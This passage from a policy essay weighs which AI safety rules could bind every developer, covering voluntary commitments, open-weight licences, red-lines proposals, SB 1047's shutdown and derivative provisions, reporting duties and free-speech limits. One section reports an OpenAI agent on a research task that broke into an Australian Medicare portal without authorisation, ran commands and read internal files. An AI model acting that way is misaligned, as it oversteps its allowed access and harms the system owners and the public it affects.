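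An agreement of this kind would be closer to a special agreement than any of the promises above, because each rival would accept limits in exchange for limits on the others. But Common Article 3 encourages enemies to make special agreements, whereas antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the largest companies.

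The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection for companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection would let these companies cooperate on safety and on countering distillation by Chinese competitors. The public would get American models to download, which the institute sees as a way to compete with China's. It puts the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face at 41% in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

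This puts the test before publication, when it can do some good. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it also gives each side something it wants and something to lose. A company that stopped submitting models for evaluation could lose its protection, which would make its talks with competitors a legal risk again.

However, the bargain would increase the number of powerful open-weight models, which is a strange thing to accept in exchange for cooperation on safety. A fixed release schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model that a company had promised by a certain date. The paper concedes that only a narrow range of models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and still safe enough to release.

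The trade would also attract only companies that fear American antitrust law. Moonshot has little use for the protection, and neither C nor D has any. To get a promise from Moonshot, a government would have to offer something the company needs, such as the overseas computing power that the United States has begun to restrict.

### Can a promise follow the weights?

A party to a special agreement makes promises about what its own forces will do, and its commanders can usually give those forces orders. B has no such control over people who download its model, so it can't promise that nobody will misuse the copies. It can promise to test the model before release, to warn the public about flaws it discovers later, or not to publish a more dangerous successor.

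The EU Code has this difficulty. Its security duties last only until a company publishes a model or retires it. If a risk becomes unacceptable after release, the remedies include restricting the model's use and withdrawing it from the market, but neither works on downloaded copies. Monitoring works somewhat better. The methods in artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview include watching code repositories and social media, so B could at least look for dangerous derivatives and report them to hosting platforms.

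B could try to pass its promises on through the licence. It might allow people to use and alter the model only if they kept the safeguards and attached the same condition to any derivative. C would probably comply, because a clinic's lawyers may ask to see the licence. D would ignore the licence. B could sue D for breaking the terms if it could find D, though it is not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

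Many developers choose licences without such conditions. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion parameters use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Both licences let people use the model for almost any purpose. European law also discourages such conditions, because if B adds one that protects the public, its licence may no longer be open enough for the AI Act's exemption from some paperwork.

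### Do promises delay laws or help write them?

Critics worry that governments use voluntary agreements as a reason not to legislate, and there is some evidence that they do. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 about compulsory rules, a spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Baker Botts says the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House endorsed this lighter approach just as calls for regulation were growing.

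Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, explained the administration's position by arguing that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption, according to The Straits Times. This is a fair argument against writing detailed technical requirements into a statute. It is much weaker against SB 53, which lets companies update their own frameworks, or against a simple prohibition such as the ban on training with nerve-agent data, which has no technical standard that could go out of date.

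Defenders reply, correctly, that voluntary agreements give legislators something to work from. Anthropic and others began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, companies at Seoul promised to write them, and SB 53 then made them compulsory for the largest developers. The EU Code requires a similar document and adds subjects that companies had left out. The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November 2026 would turn voluntary NSA testing into a compulsory 30-day review. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

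The two effects can occur together, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the accord. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a middle course, a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would have a significant say in the safety reviews. Most brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, so an AI version would no longer be voluntary if Congress kept the membership requirement.

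The larger problem for a floor that covers everyone is that the agreements reflect the experience of companies like A. Those companies wrote their frameworks around safety teams, audits and the power to switch a model off, and legislators who borrow from them will get rules that suit A. Nobody like C took part in the Seoul commitments or the accord, and both deal only with the most advanced models. A legislator would find little in either to copy into a rule that a ten-person firm could follow.

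## Which rules could bind every developer, and at what cost?

C and D need rules that work without a safety team or an auditor. Campaigners for outright bans have proposed some rules that come closer to meeting that need than the large companies' promises do.

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Z.ai.

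The campaign doesn't endorse particular prohibitions, but it gives examples. Several concern developers: deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, using AI to generate child sexual abuse material, releasing hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and building systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of them. Others, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, concern governments. The campaign also suggests banning systems that can copy or improve themselves without permission, but C would need specialised tests to tell whether its model could do this.

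The table below compares seven rules, drawn partly from these examples and partly from existing laws and bills. A statute could address all seven to "any person", so legal reach is not the difficulty. The four tests concern compliance and enforcement:

- Can someone without a lawyer understand the rule?
- Can someone obey it without staff, much money or registration?
- Does it still make sense after strangers have copied the weights?
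- Can anyone other than the developer detect a breach?

| Rule | Understand | Obey | After copying | Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No building of models for mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely, unless the developer shares the model |
| No building or sharing of models for child abuse imagery | Yes | Yes | Yes | More often, once someone shares the model |
| No removal of safeguards in order to enable serious crime | Mostly | Yes | Yes | The removal is easy to detect, the purpose is not |
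| No release of a model known to exceed a stated danger level | Only if the level is concrete | Yes, because it requires no testing | Mainly for the first publisher | After release, though knowledge is hard to prove |
| Testing before release | Partly | Only a very small test | Yes | Only for developers a regulator can find |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes, with a clear definition | Yes | For incidents the developer learns about | Only if someone else discovers the incident |
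| Keeping the power to shut a model down | Yes | Not by B after publication | Only for copies the developer controls | Yes, by ordering a drill |

### Prohibitions that depend on purpose

The campaign's weapons example would ban systems that "facilitate" weapons development. A general model that can teach virology does this to some extent, so B would need expert tests to be sure of obeying the ban. The rule in the table instead forbids building a model *for* weapons development. D knows whether that is the purpose and can obey by doing something else. Because the rule concerns each person's own conduct, it applies equally to the first person who alters a model and to the tenth.

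The rule's weakness is that violations are hard to detect. Someone can fine-tune a model on a single chip in half a day, and a person who wants a weapon has no reason to upload the result. Investigators would usually need an informer, a suspicious purchase or a seized computer. Once they had one of these, the rule would let them prosecute before anybody attempted an attack. Violations of a ban on training with particular material, such as nerve-agent data, would be easier to prove because the data itself is evidence, but the ban would need an exception for laboratories that work on antidotes.

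A ban on models made to generate child abuse imagery does best on the four tests, and British and European law already contains versions of it. People who share such models have to let others know what they are for, which leaves evidence that hotlines and platforms can look for. Detection is far from certain, since uploaders can use generic names and empty descriptions, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people.

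The third prohibition bans removing safeguards to enable serious crime. Anyone can check for the removal by sending the same harmful requests to the original and altered models, but this doesn't show why someone removed the safeguards. The rule covers a person who advertises an altered model to fraudsters, but probably not D, who may have had no particular crime in mind.

A legislator could cover D by also banning removal by anyone who knows that others are likely to use the result for serious crime. Security testers and researchers would find that version harder to obey, because almost anyone who publishes an uncensored model could foresee that some user will misuse it. Limiting the added ban to people who publish the altered weights would protect testers who keep their copies private.

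### A danger level that an individual can check

The fourth rule could do the most to keep dangerous weights off the internet, but it is also the hardest to write. "Do not release a dangerous model" is too vague for C to follow. "Do not release a model that can complete this simulated network attack without help" is much clearer, but checking whether a model can do so requires the simulation and the skill to run it. If the rule covers only models "known" to be dangerous, C doesn't have to run that test, but B has a reason to avoid testing too.

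A public body could test the strongest models and publish a list of those above the level. C and D would then only have to check whether a model was on the list, and after a short period the law could presume that everyone knew what was on it. A hosting platform could use the same list to remove copies. Criminals could also use it to learn which models to look for, so the list would do the most good if the body could test a model before the model was published.

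Copying also limits the rule, because banning D's upload achieves little once B has published a listed model. The first release matters most, and the developer responsible for it is usually a company with the means to test. A legislator could therefore require testing from developers who train a capable model from scratch, and forbid everyone else only from releasing models they know are over the limit.

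Some scientists would place a much heavier burden on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings on AI safety, says that developers should have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for instance with rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. A could at least attempt the tests, but C could not, and nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will not cross a red line. Applying this requirement to every developer would effectively ban small ones.

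A testing duty that applied to every developer would have to be very small, such as checking whether a model answers harmful requests more often after fine-tuning. C and D could both do that, but D would have no reason to, and a regulator who can't identify D can't ask for the results.

### What SB 1047 did about copies

The campaign's "termination principle" would ban systems that people can't immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of them. Taken literally, the principle would end open-weight publication. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had the same problem until its drafters narrowed the duty.

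*SB 1047 is weakened*, a commentary on the amendments, quotes an intermediate version of the bill that required the developer to be able to stop the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on computers within its "custody, control, or possession". This requirement did not cover models that the developer had licensed to others without discretion or separate negotiation, as happens under an ordinary open-weight licence. The text that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is simpler. It defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model itself and its derivatives only if the developer controls them.

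An open-weight developer could therefore have met the duty by being able to switch off its own servers, even if copies kept running elsewhere. The bill addressed those copies through duties that applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to describe how its tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm.

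This is a sensible division of duties, but the bill's definition of a derivative had an odd gap. It included unmodified copies, but apparently included fine-tuned ones only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy that someone had altered for $25, the kind most likely to have lost its safeguards. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and the separate requirement to consider later modifications would have covered much of the gap.

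SB 1047 used a $10 million fine-tuning threshold to help determine who counted as a developer. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the threshold applied to each person separately, so earlier fine-tuning by other people didn't count toward it. The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether earlier fine-tuning by others counts.

SB 1047 also applied only to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so it would not have covered B's model. But the same definition of shutdown could work for everyone if the rule were that anyone who runs a model for other people must be able to stop it. A could stop its service, and C could switch off its note-taking software. A company that hosts B's model would have to be able to stop its own copy, while D, who only uploads a file, would have nothing to switch off. Most businesses could already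 obey this rule, so compliance would cost little, but the rule would also add little. The AI Kill Switch Act would require more, but only from operators far larger than C.

Governments and companies made a similar promise in Paris on 9 November 2026. Developers committed to providing ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

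### What a reporting duty would have added in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency's site, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

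The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The Australian government objected much more strongly to how long OpenAI took to report the breach and how it did so.

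Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

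OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable after a review of that size. But Services Australia did not start closing the hole until mid-September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it.

The email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterward. A 72-hour deadline, like the ones in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, would have shortened the second period to three days but not affected the first, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

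Existing and proposed American rules would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. SB 1047 covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and a break-in at a statistics portal almost certainly didn't. SB 53, which does apply to OpenAI, also concerns catastrophes. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to a Californian official, and those laws would not have required it to tell Services Australia.

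A reporting duty for everyone would therefore need a lower threshold and a different recipient for the reports. Under one version, anyone who learns that a model they run has broken into a computer system or seriously injured a person would have 72 hours to tell the victim and a national contact point. Each government would have to keep that contact point staffed. OpenAI's email waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news then took another week to reach the prime minister's office.

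C could meet this duty with an email, and B could meet it for its own service. Neither would have to search for incidents involving other people's copies. D is unlikely to report a crime that D helped with, and many legal systems protect people from being forced to incriminate themselves. A hobbyist whose agent accidentally causes damage might report it if the form didn't ask for a name. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so it may be among the first to decide such details.

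### The cost to small developers

The most common objection to broad rules is that compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the developer. Suppose legal advice, a written safety policy and a yearly check cost $20,000. That is 2% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year and 0.0002% for one that earns $10 billion. The $20,000 is also 800 times what C spent on fine-tuning.

Even SB 1047, with its threshold of $100 million, raised fears of burdening start-ups. According to SC Media, a lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that many start-ups already receive that much funding for AI training. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that he was "not looking to cover startups" and wanted the law to be "light touch" (both quoted in Transformer's *Wiener*). Supporters of minimum obligations for every developer can't give that answer, because they aim to cover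 small developers too.

Even a small duty can add up to a large burden when it applies to every developer. If each of the roughly three million public models on Hugging Face required one hour of paperwork, their owners would spend three million hours, or about 1,700 working years, mostly on harmless models that nobody uses.

This is a strong argument for prohibitions and against universal paperwork. A person who fine-tunes a model to translate recipes spends nothing to obey a ban on weapons models, and the reporting duty costs nothing until something goes wrong. Some developers would still need advice. If C built a tool for a poison-control centre, its training data would describe toxins, and C would want to know whether the ban covered it. A regulator could reduce the cost of advice by publishing worked examples and answering questions free of charge.

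### Free speech in the United States

American courts might strike down some of these rules as limits on speech. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that such source code is protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

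*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. But another appeals court also treated source code as protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

Whether the same protection covers weights is an open question. The *Bernstein* judges stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and programmers can't read weights that way. A developer could answer that researchers share their results by publishing weights. Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted the program's function.

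The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. A law that made B wait for official approval before publishing would look most like the system in *Bernstein*. A penalty for building a model to help a terrorist would be much easier to defend, because American law gives little protection to speech that is part of a crime. An American version of the ban on models for child abuse imagery would have to focus on obscene images and on images of identifiable children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because it covered images made without any real child.

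### Research and open publication

Researchers do many of the things that a badly written ban would forbid, such as stripping a model's safeguards to test it. If the law banned removing any safeguard, a university's lawyers might stop this work even if no prosecutor objected.

Limiting the rule to people with a criminal purpose protects most researchers, but it gives less protection to those who work alone. A university laboratory can show that its project was approved, while an independent researcher may have to explain to the police why a home computer holds a model that gives advice on nerve agents. A written exception for security and safety testing would help, particularly if it also covered people without an employer. The exception would also give some criminals an excuse, so a court would have to look at what the defendant did with the model.

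Rules can also deter developers from publishing. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the revised bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". B would have had to judge whether future changes by unknown people posed an "unreasonable" risk, and would have faced heavy penalties if a court later disagreed. A rule that named a test and set a score limit would give B more certainty, but a developer could then tune a model to score just below the limit.

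The dispute over open publication became much more public on 24 July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 in two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Two days before the letter was published, a group representing 179 start-ups had written to the White House to defend access to foreign open-weight models.

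In the letter, which is on Microsoft's website, the companies concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". But once an open-weight model has demonstrably caused harm, restricting publication can protect people only from later models.

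Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined the signatories late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing a defence takes years.

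The compulsory tests that Amodei wants would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepts that the tests would work only if they applied worldwide, including in China. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

The letter and Amodei's reply disagree about the fourth and fifth rules in the table, which cover a danger level and testing. Neither objects to banning models built for mass murder or child abuse imagery, and Amodei's exemption would leave out C and D. A legislator could therefore adopt the purpose-based bans without first settling whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

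### A floor low enough for everyone

The campaigners behind the red lines call them "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and count this as an advantage, but the phrase can also be a criticism. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons and extended their talks to 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that decisions there require consensus, so one country can block an agreement and any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

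Governments may also disagree about which dangers to address. Richer and poorer countries have sharply different perceptions of AI risk, according to the introduction to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation.

The red lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. At a summit in Barbados in late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it "within the next year". French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris call. The signatures are some progress toward the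 coalition of willing states that the campaigners suggested as a first step, but they aren't an agreement on red lines.

Not every country has to agree, however. States adopted Common Article 3 by a majority vote, and the campaigners cite the Ottawa Convention on landmines, which many countries negotiated without the biggest military powers. A country can also pass the prohibitions alone, because they cost its own industry very little.

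The more serious problem is that the easiest rules leave out a lot. Prohibitions based on purpose would not have delayed Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, because their developers built them for general use. They would apply to a person who later turns such a model into a weapon, but enforcing them would require finding that person. Only a limit on releasing dangerous models would reduce what D can download, and states and companies are least likely to agree on that rule.

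### Rules that people break without consequence

If people see others break a law openly and go unpunished, they may take the next law less seriously. A blanket ban on removing safeguards from models would risk this, because thousands of altered models would be in violation on the first day and anyone could find them with a search. Requiring every developer to register would have the same problem, because most hobbyists would never hear of the requirement, and those who did would see that unregistered developers went unpunished.

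It's hard to know how large this effect would be. Common Article 3 has remained useful despite frequent violations, partly because courts can try people for war crimes many years later. But the people who break it usually know they are doing something gravely wrong, unlike someone who forgets to fill in a form. The objection is strongest against technical duties and weaker against prohibitions that most people would follow anyway.

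Penalties also need to deter individuals. SB 1047 capped some of its fines at 10% of the computing cost of training the model, which is at least $10 million for a model covered by the bill. The same formula would cap the fine for a $25 fine-tuning run at $2.50. A larger fixed fine would help only if the police caught enough people. If they identified one uploader in 1,000, a $10,000 fine would have an expected cost of $10 per uploader.

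For D, being identified matters more than the size of the fine. A government that adopted the prohibitions would therefore have to spend money on investigators, hotlines and getting records from platforms quickly. It could start with models that people openly advertise for serious crimes, since there are relatively few of them and the advertisement is evidence of purpose.
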